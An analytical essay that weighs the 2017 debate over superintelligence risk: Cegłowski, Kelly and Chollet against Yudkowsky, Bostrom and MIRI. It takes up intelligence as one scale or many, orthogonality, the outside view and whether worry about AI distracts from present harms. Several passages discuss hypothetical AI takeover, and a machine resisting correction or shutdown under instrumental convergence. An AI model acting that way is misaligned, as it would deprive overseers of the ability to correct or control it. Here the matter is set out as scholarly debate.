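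Yudkowsky also put this as a point about evidence. If a brain 100 times the size of John von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, could do extraordinary things, von Neumann himself would still have been only as impressive as he was. So the fact that he didn't take over the world isn't evidence about whether such a brain could do extraordinary things. I think this refutes Chollet's inference, but it gives no reason to believe that such a brain could do them. When Yudkowsky went on to ask whether a machine couldn't "eat the stock market" or solve protein folding, he was asking Chollet to prove a negative.

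Yudkowsky had one example of a machine far exceeding the human range. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, started from nothing and became much stronger than any human after playing against itself for three days. No person could have reinvented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the masters. Yudkowsky concluded that the range of human ability does not generally limit what a machine can do, and that if power over people is an exception, someone should explain why.

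One plausible explanation is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games at almost no cost. A machine can't practice taking over the real world millions of times. It might still learn the skills in other ways, but AlphaGo Zero is poor evidence that it would.

Human abilities also probably vary more than proponents suggest. They sometimes picture a scale on which a chimpanzee scores 60, a "village idiot" 90 and Einstein 100, with future machines hundreds of points above him. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, compared this picture with chess ratings. An early beginner rates about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and estimates for the best possible program are around 3600. The best human is over 2,500 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the best possible play. Computers first beat novices in the 1950s but didn't beat the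 world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power.

Vinding acknowledged that chess is a limited game. No one can do better than perfect play, and the best humans may be closer to that limit than to any limit in science or business. A beginner can also gain a thousand rating points through practice, with the same brain. So human brains may be as alike as Yudkowsky said even though human abilities differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from what people have learned.

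### Power from speed

Barak observed that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were large enough and ran fast enough. A machine therefore might not need to be a genius, which avoids the dispute about IQ.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had doubted the value of speed three years earlier, writing that running faster only saves time. The next year, MIRI replied to his review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014), *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. In that reply's paraphrase, Davis argued that elephants have bigger brains than mice but aren't superintelligent by comparison, and that squirrels are faster than turtles but have no decisive advantage over them.

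MIRI answered that saving time was what worried Bostrom. AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Someone who went back a thousand years with today's knowledge and technology might become very rich and powerful, and these machines would have a similar head start on us.

The arithmetic is right, but the factor of a million is based on transistors switching more than a million times faster than neurons fire. It doesn't account for how many switches make up a thought. The reply conceded in a footnote that a discovery requiring a particle accelerator would have to wait for someone to build one, and that people would then find the machine easier to monitor. Speed is still a better argument for machine power than IQ, because it doesn't depend on what a cleverer kind of mind could do.

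### People and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of a large gap in intelligence by comparing humans with chimpanzees. When Chollet complained that proponents treat intelligence as a superpower, Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. Humans have built rockets and walked on the Moon, which even the smartest chimpanzee has never done. Yudkowsky proposed testing any argument against superhuman machines by asking why it doesn't also show that humans can't far outperform chimpanzees.

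Intelligence has brought humans a great deal of power over other animals, so any argument that it never brings power must be wrong. The comparison is much weaker as a forecast about AI. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many proponents write, points out that the comparison has a sample size of one. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and the smartest animal in an area doesn't generally seem to control everything else there. The post suggests that humans crossed some divide that other animals did not. Whether there is another divide above us is an open question.

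Vinding thought the divide consisted of language and of technology that each generation improves. Individual brains explain less of it than one might expect, since chimpanzees have better working memory than people. Early humans probably had about as much potential to learn science as we do, but no culture from which to learn it. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a paper on Bostrom's argument, makes a related distinction between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other means.

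In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader quoted the writer David Chapman, who claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Another reader doubted that the difference came so late, because early humans already depended on skills they learned from each other, such as cooking. On both views, much of humans' advantage over chimpanzees comes from culture.

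Vinding concluded that humanity's step from having no science to having some can't be repeated, however much science a machine adds. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas we can understand a good deal about minds much more capable than our own.

This is a good reason to doubt that advanced machines would be incomprehensible to us, but it gives us little reason to think we would be safe from them. A chess beginner can know the rules as well as Carlsen does and still lose to him.

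One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports Vinding's account of where human power comes from. He argued that someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature. People in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017 but lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge.

Accumulated knowledge can still be dangerous to those who don't have it. If machines could build up knowledge much faster than people and copy it between machines, they might gain a large advantage without any new kind of intelligence. We can't infer from the comparison with chimpanzees whether they would, because that depends on how quickly machines could learn and build things in the world, and on how much of what they learned people could use too.

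### Can a complex mind have a simple goal?

Cegłowski's second objection concerned what a machine would want. He rejected Bostrom's orthogonality thesis because he thought complex minds were likely to have complex motivations. He expected a real paperclip maximizer to spend its time writing poems about paperclips. He cited a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that stares at its hands in despair after learning that its purpose is to pass butter.

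Gray replied for MIRI that an intelligent system needs a complex understanding of the world, but its goals can stay simple. He compared such a system to a company trying to maximize its net present value, roughly the value today of all its future profits. The goal is simple, but pursuing it takes much organization and planning. He also imagined an agent choosing between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory. If it ranks plans by how many paperclips it expects from each, it will choose the factory, however eloquently someone argues for poetry.

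The paperclip example shows that a complex planner with a simple goal is possible. But Cegłowski had claimed only that complex motivations were likely, and one possible exception doesn't refute that. The example also starts with an agent that ranks everything by how many paperclips it yields, and he doubted that a highly intelligent machine would be like that.

The company is a weaker example than Gray's argument needs, because a company plans through people, who have the usual human motives and sometimes refuse orders or leak documents. The example shows that a simple goal can organize complicated work, but not that a single complicated mind would stick to such a goal.

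Gray had a better reply, made almost in passing, that complex goals need not be humane. Humans have complex motivations and have driven other species to extinction. To argue that complexity would make a machine safe, Cegłowski would have to show that its many motives would include leaving people alone. Nate Soares of MIRI described the danger without assuming a simple goal. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die "as a side effect". His argument still assumes that the systems will have large-scale goals of their own.

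Gray did give a reason to expect machines without humane motives. He thought human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain that general problem-solving doesn't require, so a problem solver would be easier to build without them. He listed this among five beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. His argument needed a claim like this about what is likely, but he supported it only with a suggestion about mirror neurons.

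Davis had raised a different objection about motives. An AI that is good at manipulating people must understand what they consider moral, and if it understands morality, he couldn't see why it would be technically hard to make it behave morally. MIRI replied that you can understand someone's motives without sharing them. But Davis thought the machine's builders could make use of what it understood; he hadn't claimed that understanding alone would make it good.

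MIRI replied that builders can easily see whether a vision program is improving, whereas people disagree about ethics, and a machine with bad ethics may be just as capable as one with good ethics. Builders who asked the machine for the right answer would also need some way to know that it was being honest. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but engineers could still try Davis's suggestion.

### The idle roommate

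Cegłowski argued that an AI might be as unambitious as the smartest person he ever met, a roommate who lay around all day smoking marijuana and playing *World of Warcraft*. Gray agreed that humans don't maximize anything and saw this as a hopeful sign that designers might be able to build AI for limited tasks, but he gave two reasons not to expect such AI by default.

His first reason was that maximization is easier to specify than laziness. The standard mathematics of economics and AI describes an agent that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. Even a modest target may not make such an agent stop. In Bostrom's book, a machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips can keep using resources to check its count, because it can never be completely certain the count is right. A designer who wants the machine to stop has to specify how much certainty is enough.

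This matters most if designers write down the machine's goals. The neural networks Cegłowski described in his talk get their behavior from training, which may not produce the goals that are easiest to write as an equation. That weakens Gray's argument, but it gives no reason to expect idle machines instead.

The second reason was money. Companies profit from systems that solve more kinds of problems, faster and more reliably, and they have no similar reason to build a machine that only plays *World of Warcraft*. I find this much more convincing. The roommate shows that a brilliant person can be idle, but nobody could rewrite his mind. If a company's expensive new AI did nothing, its engineers would change it until it did some work. So even if most possible minds are lazy, the ones companies keep running probably won't be.

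Even a machine that works hard does not necessarily seek power. The argument that it would relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which matters most for a system that pursues large goals in many different settings. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) questioned the common assumption that a very intelligent AI would also be a general agent, able to act in many contexts. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, is superhuman at chess but does nothing to stop its opponent from unplugging it.

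Customers will often prefer one system that can do many jobs, so the market pushes toward general agents. But Gray's argument from profit doesn't show that customers will want a system with unlimited goals. A customer who orders a thousand paperclips has no use for a machine whose goal is to make as many as possible.

### Slavic pessimism

In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski doubted that programmers could give an AI values that would stay fixed through thousands of rounds of self-improvement, since they would have to succeed on the first attempt. He called this the argument from Slavic pessimism. "We can't build anything right," he said. "We can't even build a secure webcam." He cited Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, where someone had recently exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. Even heavily audited code that has been used for years can contain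 crippling errors.

The claim that engineers can't build anything right is an odd reason not to worry about superintelligence, because if it's true, a very powerful machine is more alarming. It also weakens the argument from Hawking's cat, since a machine with an internet connection could do a lot in a world full of insecure webcams. MIRI noted that people were already developing AI systems to find security holes in software.

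Gray agreed that pessimism counts against the proposed remedy, calling it "a good reason not to try to do that". He wrote that a sensible plan would avoid any need to "solve ethics" or get everything right the first time. He thought researchers should look for ways to give AI limited tasks, keep its side effects small, and make it corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down.

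This is a better plan than writing down perfect values, but in 2017 it was a list of research problems, and the same engineers who had failed to secure webcams would have to solve them. Ordinary software tolerates mistakes partly because bugs don't interfere with attempts to fix them. If proponents are right about instrumental convergence, a capable machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, so the part of the design that makes it accept correction might have to work the first time. A slow takeoff would let people find faults in that part while machines were still too weak to exploit them, but a fast one might not.

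## Does it count against an idea that it appeals to clever people?

The subtitle of Cegłowski's talk, "The Idea That Eats Smart People", refers to its second half, which was about the people who believe in superintelligence. He thought even listeners convinced by Bostrom's argument should hesitate because of what the belief resembled and how it affected the people who held it.

### The visitors in robes

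In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski imagined people in funny robes coming to your door to recruit you. They say a UFO will arrive in two years and humanity must prepare for it. You question them for an hour and can't find a flaw in their case. If you judge the claim by its own arguments, which is the inside view, you should join them. Taking the outside view means looking at what kind of claim it is and who holds it. Your visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so you would conclude from all your experience that they belong to a cult.

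Cegłowski had reason to distrust his own judgment. In his twenties, he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home at night through the forests of Vermont. Sometimes he would pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He said that AI scenarios gave him the same feeling.

He borrowed a name for the remedy from *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander described reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which won him back. This ended when he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he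 decided to believe the professors and ignore even good-sounding arguments against them.

This policy follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose one strange claim in a thousand is true, and arguments convince you of 90 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. Out of a thousand claims, you will believe about 300 false ones and, on average, 0.9 true ones. A claim that has convinced you then has only about a 0.3 percent chance of being true. If you believed only 1 percent of the false claims, the chance would be about 8 percent. So how strongly your being convinced suggests that a claim is true depends mostly on how often you believe false claims.

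Alexander also suggested that clever people might be at particular risk, because someone who has rarely met an argument above his own level has had no reason to learn this defense. He trusted his own reason in most cases and used the defense only for carefully built arguments in fields he knew little about. He was also glad that some people never develop it, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Clever people are therefore likely to be early believers in both new truths and elaborate mistakes, so we can't tell from an idea's appeal to them which of the two it is.

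### Does the speaker matter once you have heard the argument?

MIRI's reply accepted that looking crankish is some evidence against a claim. But Gray held that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once you have assessed someone's argument, facts about the person add little. Someone who looks like a crank deserves to be ignored if they have no good argument for UFOs, but not if they have good arguments for expecting human-level AI.

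This doesn't quite answer Cegłowski's story, because his visitors had an argument that you couldn't fault. Gray's principle works best when the listener can check every step. If a stranger in robes hands you a short proof in arithmetic, the robes don't matter. Bostrom's argument depends on many judgments about how minds and technology work, and a reader who can't check all of them is partly relying on the people who made them. Chris Hallquist, a commenter on Alexander's essay, added that believing one person's argument without looking further means trusting them not to have left out relevant evidence. That is a reason to read the critics as well.

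Gray also argued that the outside view is too easy to use against unusual beliefs that are true. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who doubted the Wright brothers for that reason was wrong. If the plant scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that his work would save a billion lives, people could have dismissed him because almost nobody in history could truthfully say that. Gray compared such dismissals to insulting a clown who does sums. The insult works equally well whether the clown says 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, so it can't help you find the right answer.

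This is Alexander's point about probability applied to insults. Alexander had noticed that people can make convincing arguments for false claims, and Gray noticed that they can also insult true ones. Arguments and insults can still be evidence, though. Most people who promise to save a billion lives are wrong, so it is reasonable to doubt them at first, but not to keep the same doubt once they have shown results. Borlaug could plant his wheat and the Wrights could fly their airplane, but in 2017 nobody could give a comparable demonstration with a superintelligence. People are easiest to fool with abstract argument, yet Gray wrote that dangers to all of humanity force us to rely "particularly heavily" on it.

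Cegłowski's comparison of believers to visitors in robes also leaves out the experts among them. Gray pointed out that people who took AI safety seriously included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A fairer version of the story would include several well-known astronomers among the visitors. Critics claimed expert support too. Weird Things' *how to tame your superintelligent robot…*, a blog post supporting Cegłowski, complained that people were ignoring "the skeptical consensus of AI experts". In 2017, therefore, the outside view didn't clearly favor either side, even for someone who wanted to defer to authority.

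### Religion, genies and cargo cults

Cegłowski's best-known charge was that belief in superintelligence is a religion. He said it lets atheists imagine building a God instead of believing in one at the outset. In his account, the machine is all-knowing and all-powerful, and either benevolent or the Devil. Believers feel that they must act now, and they need money. He counted four ways they think an AI could make you immortal: it could keep your body young, copy your brain into a computer, reconstruct you from other people's memories, or restore you from a backup if the world is already a simulation. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the charge almost ten years later.

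Kelly made a similar comparison the following April in his essay calling superhuman AI a myth. He called the singularity "a religious idea at this moment and not a scientific one". He compared the superhuman AI to Superman, who might exist somewhere in the universe but probably doesn't. He also compared its believers to Micronesian islanders who saw aircraft drop supplies during the Second World War and founded cults to pray for the planes to return. He suggested that a century from now, people might still be waiting for an AI to deliver its cargo.

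Kelly first argued that there was no evidence for the assumptions behind a superhuman AI, and then used "religious" to mean believing without evidence. His comparison to religion therefore depends on his earlier arguments and adds no support to them. Cegłowski meant the comparison as a separate reason for doubt, one that should persuade even people unconvinced by his other arguments.

Gray conceded that people have often expected the world to be transformed soon, and that most of them were wrong and harmed themselves by acting on that belief. But he argued that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, only one of them does so reliably, and you have to look at the arguments and results to know which. A reader in *AI Alarmism*, a thread on Boing Boing's forum, more bluntly called the comparison to religion "a fully general argument", one that can be used against anything.

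If a belief offers people something they badly want, such as not dying, we should expect some of them to hold it whether or not it is true, so the number of believers is weaker evidence for it. This is a fair objection to the hope that AI will make us immortal. It has less force against MIRI's position that an advanced AI might well kill everyone, since few people want that to be true. Fear can also draw people to a belief, as the threat of hell does in religion, but Cegłowski would need to show that fear rather than argument had persuaded the researchers on Gray's list.

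It also matters which earlier cases we compare a claim with. Cegłowski noted that the superintelligent machine resembles a genie from folklore, granting wishes so literally that people regret them. Alexander answered him in *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk* (2017), a satire posted on Slate Star Codex on April Fools' Day and presented as a lost manuscript by the English essayist. The fictional Chesterton argues that one could reasonably have doubted the Wright brothers because Leonardo da Vinci had failed to fly, but not because Daedalus had succeeded in a myth.

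A precedent is useful evidence only about what the two cases have in common. Leonardo's failure was relevant because he faced the same physics as the Wrights, but a myth about flight has no bearing on whether wings work. We can learn something from failed religious prophecies about why people believe in an approaching transformation, because the believers are human in both cases, but we can't learn how a machine would behave. The satire overreaches when it claims that such fairy tales "inevitably come true". It lists the ones that did, such as flying and breathing underwater, and leaves out the rest.

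Cegłowski's own talk contains a better comparison. It opens with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. A scientist who raised that possibility would have sounded like a prophet of doom, yet Cegłowski called the worry legitimate. The physicists calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and he explained that they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understood intelligence that well in 2016, so the question about AI was harder to settle, but it deserved to be taken just as seriously.

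### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Bostrom had tried to convey how much happiness the future might hold if humanity survives and spreads into space. If one teardrop of joy stood for all the happiness in a single life, he wrote, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski called this "a heavy thing to lay on the shoulders of a twenty year old developer". He said that multiplying such a number by even a minute probability can justify almost anything. The argument reminded him of communism, under which the authorities excused everything that was broken by saying they had to fix the world first.

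The arithmetic works the way he feared. A one in a trillion chance of saving 10^20 future lives is worth 100 million lives on average, so it would outrank a sure way to save a million people today. Anyone can make a project look more important than fighting malaria by imagining a large enough future. Philosophers call an extreme case of this "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. Alexander had never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, but he thought it commendable that the smartest people he knew declined to live by it.

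Gray's reply to this charge did not discuss the multiplication. He granted that living at a pivotal moment in history would be surprising, but said that such moments have happened before, including the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, so enough evidence should be able to convince us that we live in one. More directly, the case for working on AI risk doesn't need tiny probabilities or future galaxies. If there were a 1 percent chance that AI would kill the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives. Cegłowski's objection is strong against anyone who argues from one chance in a trillion, but not against someone with good grounds for believing the chance is 1 percent, though those grounds have to come from the inside view.

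Kelly handled this better than Cegłowski did. He thought a superhuman AI was very unlikely but not impossible, and compared it to an asteroid strike. He wrote that we should support people who look out for asteroids but shouldn't plan cities around them. He even agreed with the wider aim of giving AI systems values that match ours. That was a considerable concession from someone who thought the danger was a myth, and in practice it would have justified much of the research then under way.

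### String theory for programmers

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". He found it interesting and fun to think about, but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He said people could build "crystal palaces of thought" from first principles that no observation would disprove. He added that the more outlandish someone's ideas were, the more credit they earned from other enthusiasts, because such ideas showed the courage to follow an argument to its end.

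A long argument can easily be wrong even when each step looks sound. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent. Someone who checks the steps one at a time and finds each plausible may be much too confident in the conclusion.

MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". It tried to work on several approaches at once and to turn vague ideas into mathematics. Gray quoted Yudkowsky's advice to ask how you would build a system if you had unlimited computing power, because the answer may be simple enough to write on a whiteboard, where others can point at it and say "Wrong".

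Writing ideas down this precisely makes mistakes in reasoning easier to catch, but it doesn't show that a real machine would resemble the theoretical one. String theorists also write precise mathematics. Cegłowski had the stronger argument on this charge in 2017, though he had limited it to the technology of the time, and researchers have since gained AI systems on which they can run some of the experiments. Gray disputed that the field rewarded outlandishness, replying that researchers engaged more with Bostrom than with Kurzweil because Bostrom reasoned more carefully, but neither he nor Cegłowski offered more than an impression.

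### Do the believers behave badly?

Cegłowski thought the worst effect of the belief was what he called "AI cosplay". Bostrom's book lists six skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategizing, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski said believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through the list themselves. His favorite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and later ran OpenAI. Altman had assigned teams to reinvent cities and, according to Cegłowski, was working behind the scenes to swing an election. Cegłowski also objected to members of the "rationalist" community who called people they considered ineffective "Non Player Characters", after the background figures in video games.

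He compared such people to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who mistake their own flashlight shadows on the tent for a monster. Ted Chiang made a similar charge in his December 2017 BuzzFeed essay "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear", quoted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022). Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the worry had not come from Silicon Valley. The history supports him, since Good was a British statistician and Bostrom a philosopher at Oxford. Projection may explain why some executives found the idea so vivid, but not where it came from.

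Gray agreed that treating people as pawns was dangerous, but he doubted that people interested in AI safety did it more than other programmers. He also thought it had little bearing on the research, since nobody would base nuclear security spending on whether they liked the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

He was right that the conduct of people who predict a superintelligence has no bearing on whether it would be dangerous. Bad conduct can still be a reason to trust their unsupported word less, especially if they profit from being believed. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow, endorsing the talk on Boing Boing, suggested such a motive, which was that the story of AI let a small, rich minority see inequality as natural and, in the end, beneficial. But distrust is a reason to check their claims, and once we have checked them, we no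 longer need to rely on their word.

Conduct matters much more to the question of who should be in charge. Cegłowski warned that people who expect a machine to take over the world use that expectation to justify taking over first, so that they can fix things before the machine breaks them. This worry is more serious if the believers are right about the technology, because whoever controls a superintelligence would then have enormous power. Gray answered that developers should give the first very capable systems modest goals, but this does not address Cegłowski's complaint about the ambitions of the systems' owners.

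### Who fixes the drains?

Near the end of his talk, Cegłowski quoted a line he attributed to John Rich, that many of us will die of cholera if everybody "contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains". He thought the pressing questions about AI were how people might use it to exploit others and how it would change who has power. He said technology companies were about to put microphones in every home and had already built "a very powerful system of social control", while the people running it were distracted by a fantasy. He compared this to a scenario in which the scientists at the first atomic test worried so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons.

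He also thought the belief made surveillance worse. If better AI requires more data, believers will want to record everything. Gray saw no connection, since thinking that superintelligence is possible doesn't change anyone's view of how to collect data ethically. The charge fits people who are eager for superintelligence better than people who fear it, because those who fear it have a reason to want such systems built more slowly, and so with less data.

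To the general worry about distraction, MIRI replied that attention to one danger would probably draw attention to related ones, and that the long-term problem looked harder and so needed an earlier start. In his Slate Star Codex satire, Alexander cited Bill Gates, who had warned about AI but had also given a fortune to fight malaria, and his own medical mission to Haiti during a cholera epidemic. (Cegłowski told him that he gave to charity too, and Alexander added a footnote.) These examples of believers refute the idea that they must lose interest in everything else, but a handful of chosen cases can't show what the belief does on average.

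Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, compared how people responded to different accounts of AI's risks, to see whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from current harms. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, the study consisted of three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The warnings made participants more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about current harms stayed high. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concluded that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

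That conclusion goes too far. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments measured what individuals worry about, not what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Cegłowski had complained about the people running the industry, who were not the subjects of the experiments. The result doesn't confirm MIRI's more hopeful claim either, because the experiments found only that concern about current harms did not fall.

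Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, came closer to Cegłowski's concern by asking whether talk of extinction had distracted companies and politicians. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.) They found the claim "largely unsupported". They pointed out that Google had taken an image generator offline because its pictures were biased and inaccurate, and that California's governor had signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. These examples show that current harms still get attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

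Some work helps with both kinds of danger. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing systems could make other threats to humanity worse, in which case reducing those harms would also reduce the larger risk. Swoboda and colleagues allowed that other work on present harms competes with efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Removing biased and abusive material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent one. A regulator who has to choose between the two needs to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and can do so only by examining the arguments that one could happen.

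## Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kelly denied that one mind can be smarter than another, which Good, Bostrom and most of their critics took for granted. In his April 2017 essay, he argued that the fear of a machine takeover rests on five assumptions with no evidence behind them. He countered with five "heresies" that he thought were better supported by evidence.

| What Kelly thought believers assume | His heresy |
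|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept |
| We will give AIs a general-purpose intelligence like our own | People don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the copying of human thought in other media |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
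| An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The first heresy is more basic than the last two, which concern how far AI could improve and how much it could achieve. If the first is right, it makes no sense to ask when a machine will become smarter than people, because nothing would count as an answer.

### The ladder and the disk

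Kelly thought believers picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses higher up and machines about to climb past them. Bostrom's book draws it as a line on a graph. Kelly compared this to measuring sound in decibels, because thinking of intelligence as loudness makes it easy to imagine turning it up.

He traced the mistake to the old idea of evolution as a ladder from fish to reptiles to humans. The biologist David Hillis instead drew the family tree of life as a disk, with the earliest organisms at the center and every living species on the rim. Humans are there along with cockroaches, clams and bacteria, all equally evolved.

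Kelly then asked how anyone would rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. Scientists can measure many kinds of animal thinking, but they have no single measure that ranks these animals. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expected AIs, like squirrels, to be far ahead of us in some ways and behind in others. He pointed out that two hundred years after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

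The disk is weaker evidence than the squirrel. It shows that every living species has had the same length of time to evolve, but species on the rim can still be ranked on a single trait, as cheetahs and snails can be on speed. The squirrel's memory does show that an animal can be strong in one mental ability without being strong in others.

Kelly also asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. They told him they had no metric for intelligence and that it wasn't growing that way anyway. Kurzweil wrote to him that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so levels are added at a steady pace while the effort required grows exponentially. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

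This is a fair complaint against anyone who claims exponential growth without naming a scale, and it applies to Walsh's definition of the singularity and the I in Bostrom's equation. But it also applies to Kelly's claim that intelligence was not growing exponentially "no matter how you measure it", since without a scale there is no fact about whether growth is exponential.

### Ahead on ten scales, or on nine

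*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true. The post left open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but rejected the conclusion that "smarter than humans" would then be meaningless.

Its example was center field in baseball, a position that requires running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major league center fielder is much better than the post's author at all of these, so each is a better center fielder than he is, however the skills are weighted.

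The same reasoning works for intelligence. Suppose a person scores 50 on each of ten mental scales and a machine scores between 51 and 90 on each. Anyone who wants a single number has to average the ten scores, and the machine comes out ahead whatever weights they choose, because the person's average is always 50 and the machine's is always at least 51.

Now suppose the machine scores 80 on nine scales and 20 on the tenth. If the tenth scale has weight w, as a share of the total, the machine's average is 80 − 60w, which is above 50 when w is less than one half. The ranking now depends on the weights, but the machine is ahead unless the tenth ability matters at least as much as the other nine combined.

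Whether the gap matters in practice depends on what the tenth ability is. If it is a sense of smell, the machine could still win at trading, litigation or military planning, but if it is handling physical objects, the machine may fail at any job that requires it. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where they left their acorns, but this has not helped them much in dealing with people.

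Kelly's premise is therefore plausible but doesn't support his conclusion. It may be impossible to rank some pairs of minds by intelligence, such as a squirrel's and a parrot's, but other pairs can be ranked.

Some researchers have proposed a single scale anyway. In 2007, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

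Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is how well agent π does in environment μ, w(μ) is the weight that environment gets, and the sum runs over all the environments. This is the weighted average from the ten-scale example with many more scales. Someone has to choose the weights, and a different choice can reverse the order of two agents unless one of them does better everywhere.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses this measure as an example of "intelligence realism", the view that intelligence is one universal capacity that can be compared across all systems. Pluralists, like Kelly, think there are many capacities that no common measure covers. The paper illustrates the disagreement with the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. This works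 well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where an animal can steer by landmarks. A realist would say that ants and forest animals solve one problem, finding a path, in different ways, while a pluralist would answer that the human observer invented the common problem.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own difficulty. If any mental strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists may do better to ask about a system's other properties, such as how dangerous it is.

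Good's argument doesn't need the word either. He defines his ultraintelligent machine as ahead of humans on every scale, and the next step in his argument requires only one ability, designing machines. Engineers don't have to agree on a theory of intelligence to test whether a program designs better chips or learning algorithms than they do.

Seeing intelligence as many abilities does change what to expect. Princeton CITP thought machines would almost certainly surpass us eventually, quite possibly within our lifetimes, but gradually and in one dimension after another, so there would be no particular day when they became smarter than people. This fits Walsh's doubts about the human level as a threshold. It is also a reason to take a machine seriously before it beats us at everything, because it might pass us at AI research while still being worse at much else.

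### Wooly definitions

Cegłowski had made a similar complaint, which he called the argument from wooly definitions, the previous October. In the talk, posted on Idle Words, he noted that people use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to reason like a human, design AI, model human behavior, use language well, or predict the future correctly.

He was especially suspicious of treating intelligence like processor speed. A fast enough computer can imitate a slower one, and proponents seemed to him to assume that a smart enough mind could likewise imitate any lesser mind, no matter how differently the two were built. He added that we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, so we don't know whether it can be maximized. It might involve a tradeoff, so that anything much smarter than a person would sink into despair or spend its time in contemplation.

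Matthew Gray, replying for MIRI, treated this as a charge of equivocation: arguing that A implies B and B implies C while using B in two senses. Gray knew of no case where Bostrom had done this. In his experience, the debate hardly changed when people replaced "general intelligence" with other words.

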